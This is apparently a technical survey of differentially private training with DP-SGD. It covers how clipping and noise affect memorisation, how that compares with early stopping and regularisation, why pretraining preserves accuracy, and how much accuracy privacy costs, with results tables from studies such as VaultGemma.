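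Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, constructed a task in which gradient noise alone improves test accuracy. They trained a small network on 1,000 examples, each combining a signal that determined its label with random noise. They used gradient descent with and without noise added to the gradients. Both methods quickly reached a low training loss. When the noise in the examples was weak, both also classified almost all new examples correctly. When it was strongest, test accuracy was 95% with noisy gradients and 75% without.

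In Shi and colleagues' analysis, added noise helps the network learn the signal shared across examples, rather than hiding individuals. Plain gradient descent fits the noise in individual examples before the shared signal has had time to grow. Random noise added to the weights pushes some units past a threshold beyond which they respond strongly to the signal, so the network learns it. Shi and colleagues chose the task to prove that such cases exist and do not claim it is typical. Together with Kulynych and colleagues' experiment on altered images, their analysis shows that added noise can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy without clipping.

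### Random and wrong labels under DP-SGD

If clipping and noise suppress memorisation, a private model should fail to fit random labels that an ordinary model fits easily. van der Veen and colleagues trained the small AlexNet from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' experiments on 50,000 images of pure noise for 60 epochs. DP-SGD at ε = 20 prevented the network from memorising them, but training with the same method on CIFAR-10 produced a working classifier, with somewhat lower accuracy than ordinary training.

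With σ = 0.72, batches of 128 and about 23,000 steps, the ratio q√T/σ is 0.54. This is much smaller than a budget of ε = 20 suggests, since that budget would in principle permit extensive memorisation. Training clipped each layer's gradient separately, so 0.54 is the ratio for each layer, and the combined ratio is somewhat higher.

A private model can have low training accuracy because it has not memorised wrong labels, and still be far too confident in its predictions. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) reports an experiment that replaced each MNLI training label with a random class with probability 60% or 80%. At the 60% setting, even the best possible classifier would match only 60% of the labels on average, since a random replacement is sometimes correct. The models trained with DP-SGD were still nearly 100% confident in their predictions.

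Clipping and noise also affect mislabeled examples and rare but correct ones in much the same way, since both produce large gradients that few other examples share. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) describes the images on which a private model did worst, among those that a non-private model got right. Some were outliers or had wrong labels, and others had correct labels but looked unusual for their class.

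## Is this regularisation, or has the model just been trained too little?

Tobaben and colleagues describe private models as learning "under heavy regularization". The small gap between the models' training and test accuracy could also mean that they have not finished training. Clipping shortens the training steps, noise makes their direction less accurate, and a limit on ε restricts how many steps a developer can take at a given noise level. Any model has a small gap early in training, because it has not yet fitted the peculiarities of individual examples. If a private model never gets past this stage, it is better described as underfitted than as regularised.

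The two explanations overlap, because anything that limits how closely the model fits its training data counts as regularisation, and heavy regularisation can cause underfitting. An experiment can still test whether DP-SGD has any effect, apart from its privacy guarantee, that stopping ordinary training earlier would not also have.

### Early stopping as a form of regularisation

Take one direction of a quadratic training loss, with curvature λ and best value w*. Starting from zero, each step of gradient descent covers a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance, so after T steps the weight is

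w_T = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T) · w*.

Ridge regression instead trains to convergence with weight decay of strength α, so its weight settles at w* · λ/(λ + α). If α = 1/(ηT), this equals w* · ηTλ/(1 + ηTλ), and both methods learn almost all of a direction when ηTλ is large and almost none when it is small.

The table compares them for 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 2, as in the earlier noise calculation. These settings give a ridge penalty of 0.0002.

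| Direction | Curvature | Share learned with early stopping | Share learned with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, shared by many examples | 0.1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Intermediate | 0.0005 | 92% | 71% |
| Shallow, peculiar to one example in 50,000 | 0.00002 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

The two methods never differ by more than about 20 points, and the intermediate direction is close to that maximum. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, in the limit of very small steps, the expected error of early-stopped gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge regression. The bound is 1.69 because early stopping always leaves less of the true pattern unlearned than ridge does, but can absorb up to 1.30 times as much of the label noise, and 1.30 squared is 1.69.

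For linear models, stopping early is nearly the same as regularising. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) notes that this doesn't guarantee that either helps, and derives conditions under which stopping early does. It helps if the shallow directions mostly hold patterns found only in the training set, and hurts if they hold patterns that also occur in new data.

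*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) analyses a favourable case for private gradient descent. A limited number of directions are much steeper than the rest, so training can stop when the model has learned the steep ones and barely started on the others. Noise and early stopping then keep the model from interpolating the training data, much as a ridge penalty would. The proof depends on the sharp drop in steepness. If many directions were like the intermediate one in the table, no stopping time would separate useful patterns from accidental ones as cleanly.

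Noise cannot improve a linear model trained with squared error. Without clipping, the private weights after T steps equal the weights from ordinary training stopped at the same step, plus random noise that averages zero. This noise can only raise the expected error on new data. A private run can therefore have lower expected error than an ordinary one only if the ordinary run trained for too long or with poor settings.

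Noise also makes the stopping time more important. *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025) reports simulations of an overparameterised model at ε = 0.8, averaged over 500 trials for each number of steps. Test error fell until about step 140, then rose as the noise accumulated.

### Signs of underfitting in private models

Private training runs can be long. In Tobaben and colleagues' experiments, the search for good settings allowed up to 200 epochs with or without privacy, because a developer can train for more steps under the same privacy guarantee by adding more noise. "Too little training" must therefore mean that the model has made too little progress in fitting the data, however many steps it has taken.

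By that measure, many private models are underfitted. In De and colleagues' private runs, explicit regularisation lowered both training and validation accuracy, whereas in an overfitted model it would tend to lower training accuracy and raise validation accuracy. Their networks started from random weights, but some fine-tuned models are just as clearly underfitted. With ten training examples per class on SVHN, the private model at ε = 1 did little better than guessing, so it learned almost nothing of what the non-private model learned from the data.

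With 500 shots on CIFAR-100, the same privacy budget reduced test accuracy by less than two points. What the private model failed to fit was of little use on new images, so "regularisation" is a fair description. Whether the same training method at the same ε regularises a model or severely harms its accuracy therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

### Fewer updates without privacy

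A direct way to test the underfitting explanation is to shorten ordinary training and measure what changes. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) does this with four language models of one to three billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 3,200 records that imitate the output of a security scanner. The records include 20 planted canaries, which are made-up identifiers such as network addresses and host names. Each canary appears in ten records.

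They measured memorisation by exposure, which ranks the model's loss on a canary against its loss on 100 similar identifiers. A canary with the lowest loss has an exposure of log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. If the model has learned nothing about a canary, the canary's rank is random and its exposure averages about 1.4 bits.

All runs lasted three epochs. The ordinary runs used batches of 4, which gave about 2,400 updates. A second group used batches of 32, which gave about 300 updates, and stored the pretrained weights in a compressed 4-bit format. The private runs added DP-SGD to this second setup. The table gives average exposure, in bits, over three runs.

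| Training | Gemma | VaultGemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2,400 updates | 3.49 | 3.60 | 4.48 | 4.98 |
| Non-private, 300 updates | 1.38 | 1.24 | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 2.51 | 2.92 |

Nearly all of the reduction occurred without DP-SGD, which brought no statistically significant further change. Kapelinski and Kreutz then repeated the ordinary runs but stopped them after about 300 updates. This alone reproduced 66% of the drop between the first two rows for VaultGemma, 89% for Gemma, 114% for Qwen and 132% for Llama, an average of 100%. They conclude that researchers who compare ordinary fine-tuning directly with DP-SGD attribute to privacy a reduction that the number of updates already predicts.

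Stopping early also cut the number of times the model trained on each canary from 30 to about 4, because 300 updates of four records each cover only 1,200 records. Another control, with batches of 32 and uncompressed weights, also made 300 updates but still trained on each canary 30 times. The drop in exposure was 93% to 100% of the drop in the full second setup for three of the models, and 41% for VaultGemma. The learning rate was the same for both batch sizes, so making an eighth as many updates probably moved the weights much less.

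The study is weaker evidence about DP-SGD itself. Exposure in Gemma and VaultGemma was already at chance level after 300 non-private updates, so there was no memorisation left for DP-SGD to remove. Qwen and Llama still showed some memorisation, and their exposure fell a little further under DP-SGD, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. The privacy guarantee also applies to single records, whereas each canary appeared in ten records.

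Kapelinski and Kreutz measured only the exposure of canaries, not the gap between training and test accuracy, and their models barely learned the task. When the models sorted new records into four levels of severity, their average accuracy peaked at 30%, below the 33% they would have got by always answering "medium". Because the models learned so little, we cannot tell from them whether DP-SGD blocks memorisation while still allowing useful learning.

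Noor and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this result, because their private and non-private runs had the same number of updates, about 3,900, and DP-SGD still reduced the difference in loss between planted and unseen items at least eightfold. Both results make sense if long non-private training causes a lot of memorisation and either shorter training or DP-SGD can prevent it. In a short run, memorisation is already low, so DP-SGD can reduce it only a little further.

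Stopping early enough to prevent memorisation may reduce accuracy. Developers usually stop when performance on validation data is best, and by then a language model may have memorised a lot. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and tracked how much training text they reproduced word for word. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before task performance or validation perplexity was at its best. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Overlap of short word sequences between a model's output and its training text gave an early warning, and using it to decide when to stop reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

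*TRAP* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a score that compares a model with a reference model trained on the other half of the data. On average, this score equals the generalisation gap. Early stopping removed much of the measured memorisation but not all of it. Penalising the score during training gave a better trade-off between memorisation and task performance than differential privacy did, but without a formal guarantee. A smaller learning rate also reduced memorisation at the same task performance, which the paper could not explain. Memorisation can therefore depend on how a model reaches a given level of performance, as well as on the number of updates.

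### Private models that beat non-private ones

If DP-SGD acted only as a form of early stopping, a private model should not beat a non-private one that was stopped at the right time. Some private models do outperform their non-private baselines, but this is evidence against the early-stopping explanation only if those baselines were well tuned.

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, fine-tuned vision transformers on 10,000 images per dataset while studying membership inference attacks. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

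| Dataset | Training, ε = 1 | Test, ε = 1 | Training, ε = 8 | Test, ε = 8 | Training, ε = ∞ | Test, ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 98.7 | 80.1 |
| SVHN | 86.2 | 84.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 99.5 | 91.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the private model at ε = 8 was 4 points more accurate on test images than the non-private one, and the gap between its training and test accuracy was under 3 points instead of nearly 19. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was within the variation between runs, and on SVHN it was less accurate than the non-private model. Huang and colleagues attribute the better results to the injected noise.

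The non-private baseline was probably weak, though. It trained for the same number of epochs as the private models, nine on CIFAR-100, rather than stopping at its own best point. Huang and colleagues also chose their settings partly to make their attacks succeed, and those attacks work better on overfitted models. Tobaben and colleagues used the same number of CIFAR-100 images in their 100-shot runs, and a pretrained transformer of about the same size. They tuned the private and non-private models separately, and the non-private model was more accurate, at 91.6% against 88.1% for the private model at ε = 8. The two studies used different pretrained models, but the 80.1% accuracy of Huang and colleagues' non-private baseline could probably have been much higher.

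In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, on 300 short synthetic patient records. On 50 general sentences, the private models did better than the non-private one, with perplexities between 120 and 122 at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 180. Mivule suggests that DP-SGD acted as a regulariser and preserved what the model had learned in pretraining.

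A simpler explanation is that the private models changed less during training. All runs lasted ten epochs, but the non-private model had a lower training loss after one epoch (0.999) than the private model at ε = 8 had after ten (1.042). The private model at ε = 0.5 finished with a training loss of 6.08. Mivule did not compare the private models with an early-stopped baseline or with the original DistilGPT-2, which might have done as well on the general sentences without fine-tuning.

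The private models also seem to have been worse at the task. The non-private model's loss was about 0.30 higher on patient records outside the training set than on the training records, while the private model's at ε = 8 was about 0.03 higher. Adding these differences to the final training losses gives a loss on the outside records of roughly 0.45 for the non-private model and 1.07 for the private one.

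Shi and colleagues' theorem is harder to dismiss because it also covers ordinary gradient descent that stops early. Their task is to separate a signal from the noise in each example. The network's units respond in proportion to the input raised to a power p of at least 3 below a threshold, and linearly above it, so they respond very weakly to small inputs.

Let r be the typical length of the noise in an example divided by the length of the signal. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary gradient descent fails if r is above n^(1/p), and noisy gradient descent succeeds if r is below √n. With 1,000 examples and p = 3, noisy training has the advantage for r between about 10 and 32. The simulations fit this picture:

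| r | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

In the range where ordinary gradient descent fails, it can make the training loss as small as desired, but the test loss stays above 0.1 at every step, so stopping early cannot produce a low test loss. The theorem also guarantees a test error above 11%, but only after the network has memorised the noise in its training examples. It does not rule out good classification by a network stopped before that point, since small scores with the right sign give few errors but a high loss. The noisy run also stops early, at a time chosen to give at most 1% test error and a privacy guarantee.

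The earlier argument about linear models does not apply to this result because these units are not linear, so a random displacement can push some of them past the threshold. But the result assumes conditions far from those of ordinary fine-tuning. For a network with m units per class, the number of input dimensions must be at least of the order of m⁴n². That would be 10¹⁴ for the simulated network, which had 2,000 input dimensions. The method adds noise without clipping, and the baseline is plain gradient descent with no weight decay or other regularisation. Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis of DP-SGD by Ding and colleagues (2025) with almost the opposite finding, that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training and often still memorises noise.

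### Comparing models at equal training accuracy

A fairer comparison would use private and non-private models with the same training accuracy. A developer would fine-tune a model with DP-SGD and record its training accuracy, then fine-tune the same pretrained model without privacy, saving checkpoints often. They would compare the private model with the first checkpoint that matches its training accuracy. For Huang and colleagues' private CIFAR-100 model at ε = 8, that would be a non-private model stopped at 86.9% training accuracy.

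If the stopped model also got about 84.3% of new images right, too little training would fully explain the private model's small gap between training and test accuracy. A lower test accuracy would mean that DP-SGD favours shared patterns over individual ones more than ordinary training does at the same stage. A higher accuracy would mean that clipping and noise damage useful learning, and that stopping ordinary training early gives a small gap without that damage. Matching the number of steps would not answer the question, because clipping changes how far each step moves the weights. Each method would also need its own learning rate, and the comparison would have to cover several values of ε.

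No published study appears to have made this comparison for a pretrained model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The nearest evidence comes from small networks trained from random weights, and it is mixed. In Khatri's long run, the private network eventually fitted the whole training set and had about the same test accuracy as the ordinary network. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about the same for both networks at 100% training accuracy, as the underfitting explanation predicts. But the private network had reached that test accuracy long before it fitted the whole training set, while the ordinary network reached both at about the same time. DP-SGD apparently needed less memorisation to reach the same test accuracy.

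Shi and colleagues got a different result in a simulation where both networks reached a low training loss and so presumably classified almost every training example correctly. With the strongest noise in the examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 25 points for ordinary training and 5 for noisy training. However, they designed the task to produce such a difference.

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) uses a similar method for another purpose. It adjusts the number of epochs so that networks of different widths have the same test error, and finds that membership inference works less well on the wider ones. It treats both early stopping and DP-SGD as regularisation, but its matched comparisons are between widths.

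For pretrained models, the matched comparison might show little difference between private and ordinary training. After two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, without clipping or noise, Li and colleagues' vision transformer had learned the classes but not yet the wrong labels. An ordinary model stopped at that point has much of the selectivity that people credit to DP-SGD, but no privacy guarantee.

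## Why does pretraining keep test accuracy high?

Privately fine-tuned models often have training and test accuracy that are high, not just close, because they learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. The patterns they still have to learn are usually common to many training examples, so they can learn them despite clipping and noise.

### Private training with and without pretraining

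De and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Their best network trained from random weights classified 56.8% of test images correctly. A similar network, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with DP-SGD, reached 94.7%. The table gives their test accuracies in percent. JFT-4B is Google's internal collection of four billion labelled images.

| Private dataset | Pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
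|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet | None | – | – | – | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 24.6 points without pretraining and by 2 points with it. On ImageNet, the pretrained network reached 83.8% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% for the same network fine-tuned without privacy.

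These results date from 2022. Accuracy is probably higher with newer pretrained models, since De and colleagues found that a stronger pretrained model always gave higher accuracy after private fine-tuning, but the training settings matter too. Noor and colleagues' (2026) best private model got 73.8% on MNLI at ε = 5. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) got 87.8% at ε = 6.7 with RoBERTa-Large, an older and smaller model. Yu, Naik and colleagues used batches of 2,000 examples, while Noor and colleagues used batches of 64, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

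Pretraining helps private training far more than ordinary training. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another group's results on E2E, a task in which a model writes descriptions from table entries. Pretraining raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale of 0 to 100, from 65.7 to 69.5 in ordinary training and from 24.3 to 63.2 in private training at ε = 8.

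### What good features change

An idealised case shows why good features help so much. Suppose a developer trains only the last layer, and the pretrained network maps every cat to one point and every dog to the opposite point, each at distance 1 from the origin. Every training example then pushes the weights in the same direction, along the line through the two points. The developer takes one DP-SGD step on the whole training set, with every gradient clipped to length C. At ε = 1, this step requires a noise multiplier σ of about 3.7.

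With 10 images, the gradients add up to 10C along the line, and the noise along it has a standard deviation of 3.7C. The model classifies every new image correctly unless the noise reverses the direction, which happens with a probability of about 0.35%. With 20 images, that probability is below one in ten million. Removing any one of the 20 has little effect, because the remaining gradients still add up to 19C.

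The number of weights makes no difference here. The noise changes every weight, but the features of new images lie in only some directions, and noise in the other directions doesn't affect their scores.

Real features scatter around their class points. Suppose each image's features also have a part of length r unrelated to its class. Clipping then leaves less of each gradient along the useful line, and noise in other directions starts to affect the scores of new images. Together, these divide the signal-to-noise ratio by about 1 + r², so the developer needs about twice as many images for the same accuracy at r = 1 and about ten times as many at r = 3.

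Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) develop a full theory along these lines in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's last-layer features to converge to one point per class late in training. Wang and colleagues measure departures from this ideal by β, the largest deviation in any single feature. If all p features deviated by β, r would be β√p. They prove that the number of private examples needed for a given error doesn't depend on p as long as β is at most 1/√p, which keeps r at or below 1.

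On CIFAR-10, the median β was about 0.10 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for a ResNet-50, so the stronger model was closer to the ideal. With 768 features, the threshold is 0.036, which neither model would meet. But β is the largest deviation, and r is usually well below β√p. In practice, the transformer's private accuracy did not depend on the number of last-layer features. After Wang and colleagues slightly perturbed the features, it did depend on that number, which suggests that this advantage is fragile. Reducing the perturbed features to their main directions of variation removed the dependence.

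Ganesh and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where training starts. They describe the loss as a landscape with many valleys, some deeper than others. Training from random weights must first reach one of these valleys and then descend into it. The gradients that determine which valley it reaches are small, so noise can easily drown them out. A pretrained model already starts in a good valley, so fine-tuning can skip this first stage.

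Two of their experiments support this idea. In one, they could train on CIFAR-10 for only a few epochs with little or no privacy noise, and using all of those epochs at the start worked best. In the other, they compared three speech recognition models. The model with public pretraining and private fine-tuning ended in the same valley as a model trained entirely on public data, while a model trained privately from random weights ended in a different one. The two explanations are compatible, since a good valley may be a region of the weights where the features are already useful.

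### Why noise in millions of weights does little harm

The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, so large models should be at a disadvantage. In Yu, Naik and colleagues' MNLI experiments, the noise multiplier was 0.65 and the clipped gradients in a batch of 2,000 could sum to a length of at most 2,000C. For RoBERTa-Base, the noise is typically about 700C long when LoRA trains 1.2 million weights, and 7,300C when DP-SGD trains all 125 million.

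The first results from Yu, Naik and colleagues fitted this expectation. Private accuracy was 83.5% with LoRA and 53.1% when all the weights were trained, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. But another group soon matched the accuracy of LoRA-style methods while training all the weights, using larger batches and more precise arithmetic. Yu, Naik and colleagues concluded that poor settings had caused the 53.1% result, and then asked why the amount of noise seems to have no effect on the trade-off between privacy and accuracy in fine-tuning.

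Private training reduced accuracy less in larger models. With LoRA on MNLI, RoBERTa-Base lost 4.1 points and RoBERTa-Large lost 2.4, although the larger model's noise vector was about 1.7 times as long.

*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a larger model need not suffer more from DP-SGD's noise if the useful gradients lie mostly in a few directions. DP-SGD spreads its noise evenly over all directions, so the noise across any 100 of them has a typical length of 10σC, whether the model has a thousand weights or a hundred million. If the useful gradients lie mostly in those 100 directions, the rest of the noise moves the weights in ways that barely affect the loss.

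They tested this on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuning about 7 million of its weights on SST-2 at ε = 8. Accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They recorded the average clipped gradient at each of 2,000 steps, before adding noise, and computed the directions in which these gradients were strongest. Then they trained the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions but still adding noise to all 7 million weights. With 100 directions, the model recovered its original accuracy. (Choosing the directions this way uses the private data without protection, so it is a diagnostic and not a private training method.)

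Li, Liu and colleagues also prove a result for convex losses, which have a single valley. Let G_k be the greatest length that a gradient can have outside the best k directions. If G_k is at most G₀/k^c for some c above 1/2, the excess training loss is at most of the order of

G₀D · (√log(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, whereas the standard worst-case bound grows with its square root. Pretraining may also help by making D smaller.

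The measured gradients don't clearly satisfy this condition. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the strength of the k-th direction fell roughly as k^(−0.6). If this trend held for all 2,000 recorded gradients, about a fifth of their squared length would lie outside the top 100 directions, and this remainder would shrink too slowly to meet the theorem's condition as more directions were included. The retraining experiment suggests the model doesn't need the remainder, which may be mostly random variation between batches. Li, Liu and colleagues say their experiment does not fully validate the condition.

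### Curvature and the cost of noise

Bu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the curvature of the loss. With the best learning rate, they estimate the progress per example in one step as

½ · |G|⁴ / (B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²·tr(H) / (Bc²)).

G is the average gradient, H the matrix of curvatures, Σ the spread of individual gradients, B the batch size and c the average factor by which clipping rescales a gradient. The formula assumes that clipping barely changes the gradient's average direction. Noise appears only in the last term, which depends on tr(H), the sum of the curvatures over all directions. A model with many weights can still have a small tr(H) if the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

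Bigger batches reduce the last term but increase the first, so there is a best batch size. At that size, private training makes as much progress per example as ordinary training with batches twice as large. If the best size is moderate, privacy slows training only a little. Because tr(H) falls quickly in fine-tuning, batches of about 100 were enough for fast progress when Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

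Good features can explain why a pretrained model has so few curved directions. When only the last layer is trained and there are two classes, H is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is an example's feature vector and pᵢ is the probability of its label. Each example adds curvature only along its own feature vector, so if the features cluster around a few points, nearly all the curvature lies in a few directions. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) also shrinks as the model becomes confident, which a pretrained model can do within an epoch or two. This reasoning holds only loosely when fine-tuning changes all the weights.

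### Training the last layer, adapters or all the weights

The number of trained weights still matters when the private dataset is small. Tobaben and colleagues compared training only the head, the head with FiLM adapters, and all the weights on the VTAB-1k datasets, which have 1,000 training examples each. Without privacy, training all the weights gave the highest average accuracy and training only the head gave the lowest. With privacy, training all the weights was worst, and the head with FiLM adapters did slightly better than the head alone in most settings.

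Tobaben and colleagues suggest that private training needs more data to raise accuracy above chance when it updates all the weights than when it updates only the head. In their few-shot experiments, private training at ε = 1 needed about 20 times as many examples as non-private training to reach the same accuracy when updating only the head, and 35 times as many when updating all the weights. Yu, Naik and colleagues suggest that adding noise to every weight can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining, while adapters limit the noise to a small set of possible changes.

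The best choice also depends on ε. De and colleagues got these test accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet:

| Weights trained | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| All | 67.4 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |

Training only the last layer limits accuracy because that layer can only recombine existing features. Training all the weights can improve the features, but only if the privacy budget is large enough for the model to learn the changes. Tobaben and colleagues found a similar pattern with FiLM. Its advantage over last-layer training grew with ε and with the difficulty of the transfer. At ε = 1, last-layer training did better than FiLM on several VTAB datasets.

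These results limit Li, Liu and colleagues' explanation but don't contradict it. Their SST-2 experiment had more than 60,000 training examples, and a shared pattern is much easier to distinguish from the noise with that many examples than with 1,000.

### Does public pretraining make private learning look too easy?

*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) argues that common benchmarks exaggerate the value of public pretraining because the "private" data closely resemble the public data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet can already recognize a cat or an airplane. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without any training on that dataset, which counts as ε = 0. That accuracy is higher than the 94.7% De and colleagues got at ε = 1.

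The objection also applies to the small gap. A model that learns nothing from the private data has an expected gap of zero, because the training examples are as new to it as the test examples. Close, high accuracies on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect pretraining more than how well DP-SGD learns.

Sensitive tasks may have much less in common with web data. Tramèr and colleagues cite BASIC-L, another model trained on web images, which gets 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet without training on it. On PCam, a set of medical images, it gets only 59.6%, slightly better than guessing.

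Later work partly answers this objection. Berrada and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on general images, then privately fine-tuned them on medical datasets, including chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pretraining can transfer to specialised tasks, but point out that it is hard to tell how much pretraining helped without comparing against a model trained from random weights. Tobaben and colleagues addressed the overlap by including datasets that are hard to transfer to. Their private model reached 83.7% on SVHN with 500 shots at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning can learn a task that pretraining covers poorly, given enough data.

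Tramèr and colleagues' main objection is that data on the web may be sensitive even though anyone can read them, because people post information for a particular purpose or someone else posts it without their knowledge. GPT-2, for example, memorised one man's phone number from its pretraining data. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertised the model as private, the model could still reveal that number.

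Yu, Naik and colleagues had earlier set aside privacy concerns about pretraining data, reasoning that the pretrained models were already public and any harm had already happened. Tramèr and colleagues reject the similar argument that the harm was done when the data first appeared online, because new products built on a pretrained model can bring the information to many more people. They suggest pretraining on carefully selected data or on data whose owners have consented, though it is unclear whether such datasets would work as well.

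### Pretraining with differential privacy

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *VaultGemma* by using DP-SGD from the start of training. They trained a model with one billion weights on the same data mixture as Google's Gemma 2 models, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. With no pretrained model to start from, they relied on very large batches. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, so the clipped gradients could add up to a length of about 518,000C, while the noise typically had a length of about 19,000C.

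To test for memorisation, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model showed some. But VaultGemma was much less capable than a recent non-private model of the same size, as these benchmark scores in percent show:

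| Model | ARC-E (science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the difference in usefulness between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method.

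The relative loss was largest on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of individual facts. A fact may appear in only a few training sequences, while grammar appears in nearly all of them, so noise should hide facts more than grammar. Ramesh and colleagues also found VaultGemma less accurate on facts from Wikipedia. Its average FactScore, which measures how many of a model's factual statements are correct, was 22.0, compared with 26.6 to 29.3 for three non-private Gemma models.

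Bu and colleagues pretrained an image model without privacy on 10% of the data, then continued with DP-SGD at ε = 8. When they fine-tuned the model without privacy on two other datasets, it did about as well as conventionally pretrained ones. A small amount of public data may therefore be enough to get past the stage at which noise does the most harm.

Weak pretraining also lowers accuracy after private fine-tuning, which may be why VaultGemma did no better than guessing on MNLI when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it privately.

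## How much accuracy does privacy cost, and where is it lost?

A model's test error, the share of new examples it gets wrong, is the sum of its training error and its generalisation gap:

test error = training error + gap.

Test error equals training error plus the generalization gap. Private training shrinks the gap but raises training error, so test accuracy improves only if the gap falls by more than training error rises.

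The table breaks down the errors of the vision transformers that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 images per dataset. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | ε | Training error | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ∞ | 0.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| SVHN | 1 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ∞ | 1.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 15.7 |

On SVHN, private training at ε = 1 reduced the gap between training and test error by 5.8 points but added 13.3 points of training error, so test error rose by 7.5 points. On CIFAR-100, private training at ε = 8 reduced the gap by 16 points and added only 11.8 points of training error, so test error fell. That improvement might disappear if the non-private model were better tuned, because its gap would then be smaller.

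A non-private model that fits every training example has no training error, so the gap between its training and test error equals its test error. Closing the gap can therefore reduce test error by at most that much. On CIFAR-10 with 100 shots, the non-private test error was only 2%, so a private model with no gap would have to misclassify fewer than 2% of its training images to do better.

### How much more data private training needs

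Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how many more training examples a private model needs to match the accuracy of a non-private one. They took the accuracy of non-private models at 5 and 10 shots and interpolated between the numbers of shots they had tested to estimate where private models would match it. On average, private models needed about 4 to 8 times as many shots at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1.

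The table applies the same method to the average accuracies of ViT-B with FiLM adapters, and extends it to larger training sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy to match | Shots, ε = ∞ | Shots, ε = 8 | Shots, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.1% | 5 | 31 | 185 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.2% | 10 | 57 | 242 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 100 | 250 | over 500 |
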